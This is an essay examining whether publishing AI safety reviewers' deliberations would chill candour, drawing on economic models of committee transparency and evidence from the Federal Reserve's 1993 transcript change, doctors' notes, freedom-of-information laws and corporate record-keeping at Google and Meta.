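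A decision-maker who took both statements at face value would think the model 93% likely to be safe, but the probability given the reviewers' combined evidence is 60%. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may feel a similar pressure to agree, because they start from the specialists' draft. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by asking some reviewers for their own conclusions before they read the draft.

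This pressure, too, should be greatest on newcomers. Hansen and colleagues cite a study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), which found that stock analysts with little experience departed less from the consensus than those who had been forecasting for at least three years. Publication could therefore lead a junior reviewer to prepare harder but share less of what she finds.

### Dissenting for show

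In all these models, reviewers do not know how able they are. Those who do know may behave in the opposite way.

Suppose that reviewers in the first example know whether they are able, and that outsiders always learn the truth. Able reviewers report what they see. The rest, the guessers, know that their evidence is worthless, so their best guess is always "safe". But if they always said "safe", every warning would come from an able reviewer, and a guesser could gain reputation by issuing one. Guessers therefore issue warnings in one out of five of their reviews. A correct warning then earns a reputation of 83% and a correct "safe" only 56%, which is just enough to make up for the warning's greater risk of being wrong. A third of all warnings come from guessers. If outsiders never learned the truth, guessers would issue warnings in two out of five of their reviews.

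In *Decision making in committees* (2007), the economist Gilat Levy studied a related problem in groups. According to Hansen and colleagues, one of the results is that members who know how expert they are go against expectations more often when outsiders can see their votes. These members are trying to look as if they know something that others do not.

Ignorance is also hard to admit in public. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* analyzes committees whose members know how reliable their own information is. When outsiders are watching, nobody on these committees admits to low ability. Members with low ability vote for what their own evidence suggests, even if they think that choice is wrong. A safety committee would lose a good deal if a chemist could no longer say that she did not understand the virology results and would defer to someone who did.

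Whether publication leads reviewers to stay silent or to dissent for show thus depends partly on how well they know their own ability. A virologist with 20 years of laboratory work probably knows how well she judges a protocol. She may know much less about how well she judges what an AI model could do for a novice, because she has had little chance to find out. The models of conformity seem to fit this second kind of judgement better.

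### Pressure in closed meetings

Madison and Greenspan compared public debate with a private discussion in which people speak freely. But in many private discussions, people hold back because the chair and the employer are listening.

The economist Canice Prendergast described the problem in a 1993 paper on "yes men", which Prat summarises. An employee investigates something for her boss and has some idea of what the boss already believes. If her pay depends on her report, she shades it towards that belief. The boss can get an honest report by paying her the same whatever she says, but then she has no reason to work hard on it. The boss has to choose between effort and candour even though no outsider is involved.

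Levy found that secrecy can also create conformity. When outsiders see only a committee's decision, they judge each member by it, and members go along with the committee's existing bias. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Publishing individual votes removes this effect. On this account, a safety committee that needed a two-thirds vote to stop a launch would stop even fewer launches if it voted in secret. If it needed two thirds to approve a launch, secrecy would lead it to approve fewer. Levy also found that a secret vote with the right voting rule can lead to better decisions than an open one.

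Some fear of blame can also improve a committee's decisions, even though members dislike the pressure. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) studied committees whose members expect interested observers to blame them for an unfavourable vote. They concluded that open voting suits committees whose members fear blame too little, and secret voting suits those whose members fear it too much. Open voting is especially useful when members or voting rules lean too far against a proposal.

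Reviewers at an AI company may fear their employer's blame for delaying a model more than the public's blame for approving a dangerous one. Anthropic's chief executive already receives the internal feedback, so a reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model reveals this to her employer even if nothing is published. Publishing her comments would also show them to people who might blame her for approving a dangerous model, which could make it easier for her to object. Publication would help little if she expects both her employer and the public to see "safe" as the competent answer. She could also still avoid both audiences by raising her doubt before the meeting.

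## The case that publication moves the discussion off the record

A reviewer who raises a doubt with colleagues over lunch instead of in the recorded meeting keeps it from outsiders but still lets the committee act on it. Economists call such an unrecorded exchange a pre-meeting. If everyone who decides is at the lunch, publication may not change the decision but may make the transcript nearly worthless. If someone is absent, the committee may make a worse decision than it would have in secret.

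Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, worked out when members would want such a lunch. They had central banks in mind but thought their analysis fitted many committees. Suppose three safety reviewers are deciding whether to loosen the safeguards on a released AI model. Before they look at the evidence, loosening is as likely to turn out well as badly, but a bad outcome would do more harm than a good one would do good. They should therefore loosen the safeguards only if all three see evidence that it will turn out well.

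In a simple model of this argument, half of all reviewers are able, and no reviewer knows whether she is one of them. Able reviewers always read the evidence correctly, so they agree with one another. The others read it no better than chance. All reviewers want the right decision, but they also want outsiders to think they are able, and outsiders never find out whether the decision was right.

Out of 64 such reviews, all three reviewers see good evidence in 14. Any one of them is able in 9 of those 14. When outsiders hear that the committee has loosened the safeguards, her reputation therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.64. She is able in 23 of the other 50 reviews, so a decision to keep the safeguards lowers her reputation to 0.46. Loosening proves that the three agreed. Keeping the safeguards may mean that they disagreed, and disagreement is a sign that somebody was guessing. If a share π of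 reviewers is able, the two reputations are:

after a change: π(1 + 2π + π²)/(1 + 3π²)

after no change: π(7 − 2π − π²)/(7 − 3π²)

A committee that deliberates in secret can therefore make the wrong decision to improve its members' reputations. When two reviewers see good evidence and one sees bad, they should keep the safeguards, but loosening them would add 0.18 to each reviewer's reputation. Reviewers who care enough about that will sometimes loosen them. They can't do it every time, because outsiders would then stop taking the decision as a sign of agreement. Concern for reputation biases reviewers towards whichever decision requires more agreement. If the committee should loosen the safeguards unless all three reviewers see bad evidence, keeping them would make the reviewers look united, so they would be too cautious.

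Publishing a transcript removes this temptation. Outsiders can judge each reviewer by what she said, so the decision itself does nothing for her reputation. She also has no reason to misreport her evidence, because her colleagues' evidence is more likely to agree with hers than to contradict it. The committee decides correctly, but its members are now exposed to outsiders' judgment of what they said.

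| What the transcript shows | Her reputation |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.64 |
| She and one colleague agree, and the third differs | 0.50 |
| She is the odd one out | 0.17 |

The reviewers split in 36 of the 64 reviews, and each time one of them drops to 0.17. If they compare their evidence beforehand, they can agree on what to say and prevent that drop. When all three do this, outsiders know as little as they would about a secret committee, and the reviewers are again tempted to loosen the safeguards for show.

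### When a pre-meeting is worse than secrecy

Suppose that two of the reviewers share an office, the third works in another city, and good evidence from any two of them is now enough to justify loosening the safeguards. A secret committee makes the best use of its evidence, because neither decision looks more united than the other. With a transcript, the two who share an office may settle on a common line in advance. If they disagree, the third reviewer's evidence should decide the matter, but they have already agreed to argue for keeping the safeguards, and they outnumber her. In 12 of the 64 reviews, the committee keeps safeguards that it should have loosened on the combined evidence, and loosening them would have turned out well in 9 of those 12.

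The pair hold the pre-meeting only if they care enough about their reputations to give up a colleague's evidence. Otherwise, they skip it, and publication gives outsiders a full account of a sound decision.

The comparison is closer when the committee needs good evidence from all three reviewers. A secret committee is tempted whenever any two of the three see good evidence. The pair in the office can go wrong only when they disagree and the absent reviewer has seen good evidence, which is less common. But pretending to agree then raises their reputations by 0.25, from 0.39 to 0.64, while the secret committee's members would gain only 0.18, so the pair give in more easily. The pre-meeting leads to worse decisions than secrecy when reviewers care moderately about their reputations, but to better ones when they care a great deal. It also risks deadlock if a change needs a unanimous vote, because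 an absent reviewer who no longer trusts what the pair tell her may vote against every change.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that able people always agree. But two good biologists can read the same virology result differently, and outsiders who know this will not think much less of either. The argument depends less on the assumption that outsiders never learn the truth. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, show that even if the truth came out later, members who had heard one another's evidence would all claim to have held the view that by then looked most likely to be right.

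### The Federal Reserve's governors

The Fed's interest-rate committee includes up to seven governors, counting the chair, who all work together in Washington. It also includes the 12 presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, who live across the country and five of whom vote at any time. Until 1993 most members believed that nobody kept a word-for-word record of their meetings, and since then they have expected the transcripts to become public. If the model is right, the governors should have begun to settle their differences among themselves, while the presidents had less chance to.

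Greenspan predicted this in a passage that Swank and colleagues quote, warning that members would tend to settle their positions privately, one to one, and use the official meetings only to announce them. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such discussions in a memoir. In the week before each official meeting, Greenspan visited the governors one by one, explained his view of the economy and told them which way he was leaning. Later he did this at the Board's own meeting on the Monday before. The presidents took no part in these talks. Meyer called the Monday meeting a "much truer give-and-take" than the official one, with its "prepackaged presentations".

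Meyer arrived three years after the change, so his account cannot show that publication started the practice. Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman, described a similar practice in a 1988 book: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." The governors were evidently arguing in private even when they still thought the committee's debates were private too.

The record of dissents is better evidence that something changed. Swank and colleagues compared 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after. Subtracting the governors' dissents from their totals gives the number of dissents by presidents.

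| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors' dissenting votes | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents' dissenting votes | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Governors' voiced dissents | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents' voiced dissents | 31 | 22 | −29% |

The pattern lasted. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) compiles the committee's dissents from 1936 to 2013, and *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) breaks down the later ones. Governors dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993, about 5.5 times a year, and only four times in the following 20 years. The presidents' rate fell much less, from 4.6 a year to 3.6.

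Easier decisions do not seem to explain the drop in dissent. The Fed changed its main interest rate ten times in 1994–97, twice as often as in 1989–92, and seven of the changes were increases. When governors had dissented, they had usually wanted lower rates, so the increases should have led them to dissent more often.

Calomiris and Mamaysky state flatly that governors negotiate their embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But a missing dissent could equally mean that the governors had come to agree, or that they disagreed and told nobody. Calomiris and Mamaysky also summarise a study by Cannon (2015), which looks at what members said as well as how they voted. After 1993 members made fewer but longer comments, and the governors changed more than the presidents. The tone of the presidents' remarks continued to predict the economy, while the tone of the governors' remarks, which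 had moved with the economy before 1993, now moved against it. One would expect this if the governors had stopped telling each other what they thought in the meeting, but it doesn't show that they were doing so elsewhere.

The pre-written speeches that became common after 1993 are also ambiguous evidence that discussion moved off the record. Swank and colleagues argue that members who wanted only to copy the chair would have prepared less and waited to hear him. But a member can write a speech without agreeing it with anyone first. Colleagues told Meyer that members had begun reading from scripts because they wanted to sound "coherent and graceful" when the transcripts were released five years later, and he soon did the same.

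Greenspan's standing is the main rival explanation. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents* links the scarcity of dissent under him to his growing influence, and also finds that members voted differently depending on how many colleagues had already dissented. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports research finding that leadership affected how members deliberated more than transparency did. Meyer (1998) described two traditions, that the chairman is always on the winning side and that members try to reach a consensus, and said that more than two dissents at a meeting were rare. Greenspan was the most powerful chair in decades, and as his power grew, his colleagues at the Board might well have stopped voting against him whether or not transcripts were published.

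Dissent has also varied a good deal while the rule on transcripts stayed the same. In *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views* (2024), Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, counts 1.03 dissents per meeting in 2010–13 and 0.31 under Jerome Powell, who became chair in 2018. He conjectures that the governors had begun to steer the regional banks towards presidents who shared their views, and that members had come to see public disagreement as unhelpful. If he is right about the first, a committee can lose its dissenters through hiring, and then there will be little debate in the official meeting or at the lunch.

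Hansen and colleagues accept that the chair talked privately with governors, but doubt that these talks explain their results. They had found that after 1993 newcomers brought more data to meetings than veterans did, and dissented less. When they dropped every governor except the chair from the analysis, leaving the chair and the bank presidents, these results became stronger. The presidents had not been part of the private talks, so publication must have affected them in some other way. Perhaps the presidents worry more about their careers, because they answer to the boards of their own banks and Congress also scrutinizes them.

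The authors also note that the committee tries to stay close to the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal openness law that does not strictly bind it. They read the law as ruling out a pre-meeting of the whole committee, but not a conversation between two members.

Hansen and colleagues' test shows that publication can change people who have no pre-meeting to go to, but it is weaker evidence about the governors. It compares newcomers with veterans at the same meeting, so it would not detect a change that affected all governors equally, such as moving their arguments to the Monday meeting. Both accounts may be true. The governors may have settled things in Washington, while the junior presidents, who had nowhere else to speak, became better prepared and more timid.

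Recent votes suggest that transcripts are not the deciding factor in whether governors dissent. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) names only two governors who dissented in the three decades after December 1994, Mark Olson in 2005 and Michelle Bowman in 2024. In July 2025, Bowman and Christopher Waller both voted for the lower rates that President Trump was demanding (Axios, *Fed leaves interest rates unchanged amid Trump pressure, dissents*, 2025). Stephen Miran dissented for lower rates that October and again in April 2026. In October 2026, Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to fire, voted for higher rates alongside the president of the Cleveland Fed. In the model, members hide their disagreements because outsiders take them as a sign of incompetence. But when outsiders are divided over policy, a governor may gain at least as much respect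 by dissenting as by agreeing.

Swank and Visser (2008) call the Fed evidence "suggestive" in the published version of the 2007 paper, and that seems fair. The governors had somewhere else to talk, and they stopped disagreeing on the record, but nobody has shown that the transcripts led them to move the same arguments off the record.

### Doctors' notes

People can also keep talking as before but change what they write down. Defensive documentation means writing a record, or not writing one, to protect oneself or one's organisation from later blame. Swank and colleagues cite Alasdair Roberts's work on how governments responded to freedom-of-information laws. The responses ranged from altered record-keeping to "outright failure to create records".

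American doctors' notes provide a useful test because patients gained access to them on known dates. In 2010 the OpenNotes project began inviting the patients of 105 primary-care doctors in Boston, Pennsylvania and Seattle to read their doctors' notes online. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco et al., 2012) reported that between 3% and 36% of the doctors, depending on the site, said they had changed what they wrote, especially about subjects such as cancer, obesity, mental health and drug use. Up to 21% said that notes took longer to write. None of the doctors chose to stop sharing their notes when the trial year ended.

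Those figures are doctors' reports about themselves. A federal rule that took effect on 5 April 2021 required health-care providers across the country to give patients prompt electronic access to most notes, which allowed a test that did not rely on doctors' memories. In *Assessing the impact of patient access to clinical notes on clinician EHR documentation* (2022), A. Jay Holmgren and Nate Apathy examined usage data from clinicians' record-keeping software and found no meaningful increase in the length of notes or the time clinicians spent writing them.

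The two findings are compatible, because a doctor can change a word without changing the length of a note. A doctor who now writes "body mass index" instead of "obesity" probably thinks about the patient as she did before. It would matter more if she left out an early suspicion of cancer or abuse that the next doctor needed to know about, but neither study could detect that.

Patients' access to the notes is the most likely cause of the changes that doctors reported, since the survey asked them about it directly. But American doctors had long written these notes for insurers, and with malpractice lawyers in mind, so some of their expected readers were already looking for mistakes before patients gained access. Publication would be a bigger change for a safety reviewer whose comments go only to colleagues and directors, and that reviewer might react more strongly.

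### Officials and the empty archive

Critics of freedom-of-information laws often warn that officials will stop putting frank advice on paper, leaving historians with "empty archives". Britain's law came into full force in January 2005. Tony Blair, whose government had passed it, called it a foolish mistake in his memoirs, partly because he thought governments need to discuss difficult issues in confidence.

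Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover looked for this effect in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*, published in 2010 and based largely on interviews with officials. They found little evidence that the Act had made advice less frank or records much thinner. Some officials described cases in which colleagues had written less, but often also attributed this to other causes, such as email, the fear of leaks and ministers who preferred to settle things informally. Some thought it more dangerous to have no record of a decision than to have the record released.

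The informality also began before the law could have caused it. In July 2004, six months before the public could make requests under the law, Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons criticised how informally Blair's government made decisions.

Interviews are weak evidence on this question because an official who has stopped keeping proper records has good reason not to admit it, and a retired one who dislikes the law may exaggerate its effects. The House of Commons Justice Committee heard from people on both sides in 2012 and could not conclude with certainty that the Freedom of Information Act had made advice less frank.

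Comparing old files with new ones avoids that problem. For *In Search of the Chill* (2003), the Canadian archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois compared government records from before and after Canada's 1983 access law. They found little sign that the law had changed how officials kept records. Archivists cannot recover what officials never wrote down, but they would probably notice if a department had stopped recording its arguments.

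Most officials seem to have kept writing papers. People request only a small share of these, and the British law lets departments withhold some policy advice. An official might feel differently about a memo if she knew it would be published with her name on it.

### Companies that expect a lawsuit

The clearest evidence of an organisation deliberately changing what it keeps on record comes from Google, which did so because of litigation. In 2008, facing growing legal scrutiny, the company sent employees a memo asking them to think twice before writing about sensitive matters, and made its internal instant messages "off the record" by default. Its later "Communicate with Care" training advised employees to avoid terms that could look bad in an antitrust case and to bring lawyers into sensitive written discussions. Many chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody switched their history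 on, and Google left that choice to employees even when the law required it to preserve evidence.

In 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing a case brought by the games company Epic, found that Google had failed to preserve chats as it should have. In some of the messages in evidence, employees asked to turn chat history off before discussing a sensitive topic. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the government's case over internet search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he imposed no penalty for it. Google has said that it takes its duty to preserve evidence seriously and has handed over millions of documents.

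These chats are stronger evidence that a discussion moved than anything in the Fed's records, because they show employees moving it. But the employees were not preparing for publication. A lawyer in a lawsuit picks the worst sentence out of millions and reads it to a jury, whereas a company that publishes a whole review can at least show the sentence next to the reply it received. Google's employees also seem to have changed their records more than their thinking, since people who turn off a chat's history still intend to have the conversation. The missing records make it harder for colleagues to find out, two years later, why the company made a decision.

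Meta's case is more troubling, because it may have affected the research itself. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. According to documents that whistleblowers gave to Congress, the company had responded to Haugen's leak by suggesting that researchers limit the risks of sensitive work either by involving lawyers, which might keep it confidential, or by describing their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

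Other evidence came from the courts. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, Yvonne Williams, refused to let Meta keep certain exchanges between its lawyers and researchers confidential. She found that lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Filings that became public the next month described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta stopped the project because of these results, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. In early 2026, lawyers in New Mexico and Los Angeles put the company's internal documents before juries.

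Meta's researchers were responding to a leak and the lawsuits that followed, which differ from a standing promise to publish. Nobody selected Haugen's documents to give a fair or complete picture, and the people who wrote them had no warning of their release. The former researchers' accounts are also allegations by people in dispute with the company. But if they are right, Meta's lawyers influenced which questions researchers asked as well as how they wrote up the answers. An AI developer with the same fear of disclosure could drop a test from its plans, and its reviewers would then have no result to discuss, on or off the record.

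## Do people disagree less once their words are published?

The best test comes from the US Federal Reserve, where staff kept records of private meetings without most members' knowledge. From the mid-1970s, they taped the interest-rate committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed a nearly word-for-word transcript, recorded over the tapes and filed a copy of the transcript.

Hansen and colleagues report that most committee members learned during a conference call on 15 October 1993 that the transcripts existed. The call fell between two congressional hearings on the Fed's openness. Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, was pressing it to open up. Greenspan, who had just predicted that publication would ruin the meetings, was at first evasive with Congress about the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed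 to release the old transcripts after five years. It formally extended the rule to new meetings only in February 1995, but from November 1993 members largely took it for granted that outsiders would one day read what they said.

A committee that meets in secret usually leaves no full record to compare with its public meetings, but in this case researchers can read both. Greenspan led the committee before and after the change, and many of the same members served under him in both periods. The pressure to publish came from outside, and most members were surprised to learn that the transcripts existed, so the committee did not open its meetings in response to changes already under way in its debates. Four members had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993, but the estimated effects tended to grow when Hansen and colleagues excluded those members.

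Every member lost their privacy at the same time, so the Federal Reserve experiment has no comparison group. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of any other change in late 1993 for an effect of publication. The experiment also tests only one form of disclosure, the delayed verbatim transcript.

### Disagreeing with Greenspan

Each meeting under Greenspan had two main discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from material they had prepared in the weeks before. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. All 19 members could speak, but no more than 12 could vote.

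Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied how often members of the Fed's rate-setting committee disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest rate proposals between 1989 and 1997. They used scores based on each member's remarks in the policy discussion: 0 for accepting his rate, −1 for wanting a lower one, and 1 for wanting a higher one. Members were less likely to disagree after 1993, even after accounting for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. In their 2004 working paper, they found the same for the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

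Voiced disagreements fell by 44% in Swank and colleagues' counts, given in the previous section, apparently among voting members only. The starting number was small, so the drop was about two fewer disagreements for every three meetings.

Meade and Stasavage used members' votes to check whether publication was responsible. The Fed had always published votes, so the transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently. If votes had changed along with speech, the likely cause would have been something else, such as easier decisions or a more persuasive chair. They applied the same statistical model to votes and found no effect. They also expected members to become more consistent, since a transcript would expose anyone who argued against a proposal and then voted for it. Members did this less often after 1993.

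The check is less reassuring than it sounds because, on the same counts, dissenting votes fell by 63%, even more than voiced disagreements did. Meade and Stasavage's model may have correctly attributed the drop to economic conditions, or there may have been too few dissenting votes for it to detect a real change. Swank and colleagues counted the same drop as evidence for pre-meetings, while Meade and Stasavage's argument depends on publication not having changed the votes. If something other than publication made members vote with Greenspan more often, it could also have made them agree with him aloud.

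Members had disagreed less to begin with than researchers first thought. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported that 28% of voters and 34% of non-voters spoke against Greenspan's proposed rate. She corrected these figures to 11.8% and 19.3% after the economists Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni alerted her to an error. Both are still well above the 7.5% dissent rate in official votes. Meade suggests that members who disagreed only slightly said so but voted with the chair, perhaps to protect the institution or to influence a later decision. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference and 9% in official decisions. A count of votes would miss most of the disagreement that publication might suppress.

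The political scientists Joseph Gardner and John Woolley, writing for LSE, were not persuaded that the transcripts caused the fall. They called it small, and pointed out that new appointments had added moderates to the committee and that Greenspan might have been seeking more agreement. The point about appointments deserves weight because UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences between individual members, often over how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. If members do differ in this way, a few changes of personnel could reduce disagreement without anyone becoming less candid.

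### The same people before and after

To account for turnover, Hansen and colleagues studied only the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts became known, comparing how they spoke in the four years before and the four years after.

Some of their measures are counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. For others they used topic modelling, in which a program sorts words into groups that tend to occur together. The program found 40 groups, many of them recognisable as subjects such as inflation, trade or commodity prices, and estimated how much of each member's remarks belonged to each. The researchers then used Meade's coding to find which topics members had talked about when they disagreed with Greenspan, so that they could estimate from anyone's mix of topics the probability that the person had voiced no dissent. This estimate can pick up smaller shifts than a yes-or-no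 coding, but it takes no account of what members said about each topic.

The table gives the average change, after allowing for recessions, economic uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words per member | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Statements | −10% (not significant) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (not significant) | −29% |
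| Numbers used | +53% | +45% |
| Estimated probability of no dissent | not measured | −1% (not significant) |

In the policy discussion, a typical member went from making about six statements a meeting to about five, but the statements were longer and contained more figures. The meetings had become more scripted and less conversational. But members' estimated willingness to dissent barely changed and, if anything, rose slightly. This does not match Meade and Stasavage's result, but the measures and the people differ, and some of the fall that Meade and Stasavage found may have come from members who joined or left.

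Hansen and colleagues did not regard these averages as a good test of publication's effect. Other changes could have contributed to the figures in the table. After 1993 the Fed began to "lightly edit speakers' original words" to make the transcripts easier to read. Removing brief interruptions would have reduced the number of statements and questions even if nobody spoke differently. The economy also changed, and the topics members discussed followed it closely. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published an article that may have made discussions of interest rates more technical at every central bank.

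### Newcomers and veterans

The theory of career concerns offers a way around this problem, because it predicts that publication affects newcomers most. A recession or a new editing policy should affect everyone at a meeting in much the same way. Hansen and colleagues therefore asked whether newcomers changed more than veterans did. They measured experience in years spent working anywhere in the Federal Reserve System, including years before joining the committee, and fitted this equation to each measure of speech:

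speech = member's usual level + meeting's average level + η · experience + φ · experience · after

The first term controls for each member's habits, and the second controls for anything that affected the whole meeting. The coefficient η measures how members' speech changes with experience. "After" is 0 until October 1993 and 1 from November, so φ measures how much the effect of an extra year's experience changed once members knew about the transcripts. For numbers used in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years in the system, or 48% of the earlier average.

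Newcomers might already have been drifting away from veterans before the change. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis on meetings held before the real change, as if it had happened in October 1990. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to members with 20 more years' experience.

| | After the real change | After the pretended change |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
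| Time spent on data, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +78% | −27% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
| Estimated probability of no dissent | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right-hand column are. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newcomers were not already changing how they spoke. That seems right for most rows, but in the first, the use of numbers rose almost exactly as much after the pretended change as after the real one, in a smaller sample with more noise. The researchers attribute this to chance. It could also mean that newcomers were starting to use more numbers in the economic discussion before they had any reason to think of outside readers.

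### Did members work harder?

The policy discussion gives better evidence of effort, because it is hard to quote figures in reply to the chair without having studied them first. Newcomers used many more numbers there after the real change and, if anything, fewer after the placebo change. Excluding the governors made the increase even larger, but excluding the year around the discovery made it smaller and no longer statistically significant.

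In the economic discussion, newcomers also moved away from the topics the rest of the committee was discussing, by 1% to 7% on three measures of similarity. They could have added figures just to impress future readers, but this change in topics is what one would expect from people who had found something new in their preparation. Members who wanted only to look safe would probably have stayed close to their colleagues' topics. The evidence for the change is weaker when the analysis uses a different number of topics.

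Gardner and Woolley looked at a different sign of effort, how often speakers gave reasons. They listed words and phrases that people use when they argue for a conclusion, and counted the sentences containing them in every regular meeting from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences was 14.3% before the change and 18.6% after it, but the rise began almost exactly when Greenspan became chair in August 1987, six years before the change. After allowing for who was in the chair, the state of the economy and several features of each meeting, they found that publication had no significant effect on reasoning in either direction.

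This result is compatible with Hansen and colleagues' evidence on newcomers. Gardner and Woolley measured the committee as a whole, so the average could hide a change among newcomers. A member can also bring better data to a meeting without using "because" or "therefore" more often. The studies give fairly good evidence that publication made newcomers prepare more, but little evidence that it made the whole committee reason better.

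### Did they become less candid?

The clearest loss was that newcomers spoke less often in the policy discussion and asked far fewer questions. The drop in statements held up in every version of the analysis that changed which members or meetings were included, and the drop in questions held up in all but one. Light editing probably doesn't explain these drops, because editors would have had to remove newcomers' interruptions much more often than veterans'.

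Members who asked fewer questions were not necessarily hiding anything. A well-prepared member may have fewer questions to ask, and one who reads from a script has fewer chances to ask them. But people also use questions to admit ignorance or to test a doubt before defending it. A safety reviewer who stopped asking how a virology score was calculated might miss a mistake, even if she never concealed an opinion.

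Gardner and Woolley found less change in how members talked to one another. Members used fewer contractions such as "I'm" and "you'll" just after the change, but this largely wore off. They addressed one another by name as often as before, and the speaker changed about as often. Hansen and colleagues, however, cite the same research as showing that the number of speakers per 100 words fell in the years they studied. Both may be right, since the raw figures can fall for reasons other than publication.

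Newcomers' estimated probability of voicing no dissent rose by about three percentage points relative to veterans'. By Meade's corrected figures, members opposed Greenspan's rate about 15% of the time, so this would be roughly a fifth of all voiced disagreement. The result held when the researchers left out members who knew about the transcripts early, and when they left out the year around the change.

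The evidence that newcomers dissented less weakened when Hansen and colleagues measured dissent differently. They had chosen 40 topics because the groups were easy to interpret, but a model with 70 topics fitted the transcripts best. With 70, the effect on dissent was no longer statistically significant. They describe its size as similar, but it is 1.3% in their appendix, compared with 3.5% in the main analysis. Newcomers also seemed to dissent less under Meade and Stasavage's own coding of who disagreed, but the difference was not significant.

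A further weakness of topic models is that more than one set of topics can account for the same text equally well, so the answer depends partly on assumptions the researcher makes in advance. In *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis*, Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024) demonstrated this for the type of model that Hansen and colleagues used, and proposed reporting the full range of answers that different assumptions allow. Their example was the research on the Fed's transcripts. The problem affects the estimates of dissent and similarity, but not the counts of statements, questions and numbers, which need no topics.

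A more recent study, *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026), covers a much longer period. It uses an index of hidden disagreement that Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang built from the language of members who cast dissenting votes. The index runs from 0 to 1, and its average in the transcripts was 0.43 before October 1993 and 0.24 afterwards. This difference gives only limited support to Meade and Stasavage, because the index fell from the early 1980s until the early 2000s. With a decline that long, the average would be higher before almost any year in the middle than after it.

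Ortiz and Rodrigo also compared the index based on the transcripts with the one based on the minutes. The correlation between them across meetings fell from 0.81 before the change to 0.66 afterwards, so the minutes became a poorer guide to how much members disagreed in the room. They see this as consistent with more guarded discussion, but the Fed had also replaced its earlier, shorter summaries with fuller minutes, which makes the two periods hard to compare. They detected no change in what the remaining disagreement implied about future economic growth.

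The evidence that members voiced less disagreement after 1993 is much stronger than the evidence that publication caused it. Meade and Stasavage cannot easily separate the effect of publishing the transcripts from the effects of Greenspan's growing authority, changes in membership or a decline that was already under way. Hansen and colleagues can separate them better, but their result on dissent is fragile. There is more solid evidence that publication made newcomers take less part in the discussion.

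### Newcomers' influence

If newcomers prepared more but joined in less, other members might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence. They reasoned that when a member says something informative, others will take up the same topics later.

They first compared each member's topics with those that every colleague raised later, either in the policy discussion of the same meeting or at the next meeting. They then calculated a score for each member in much the way that Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages, where a link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. If W(i, j) is the share of colleague j's later resemblance to the committee that belongs to member i, the scores satisfy:

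influence of i = Σ W(i, j) · influence of j, summed over all colleagues j

A member therefore scores highly if influential colleagues take up her topics. A separate measure of her influence on Greenspan multiplies this score by her share of the similarity between his later topics and those of the members. Greenspan mattered most because the committee rarely, if ever, adopted a policy he opposed.

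After the change, newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. Newcomers took less part in the debate, but what they said seemed more informative.

The results within a single meeting give this conclusion little support. Newcomers' influence also rose within meetings, but a test using October 1990 as a false date for the change found increases that were about as large or larger, though not statistically significant. The results from one meeting to the next are more convincing, because the same test found almost no effect on newcomers' influence over the committee as a whole.

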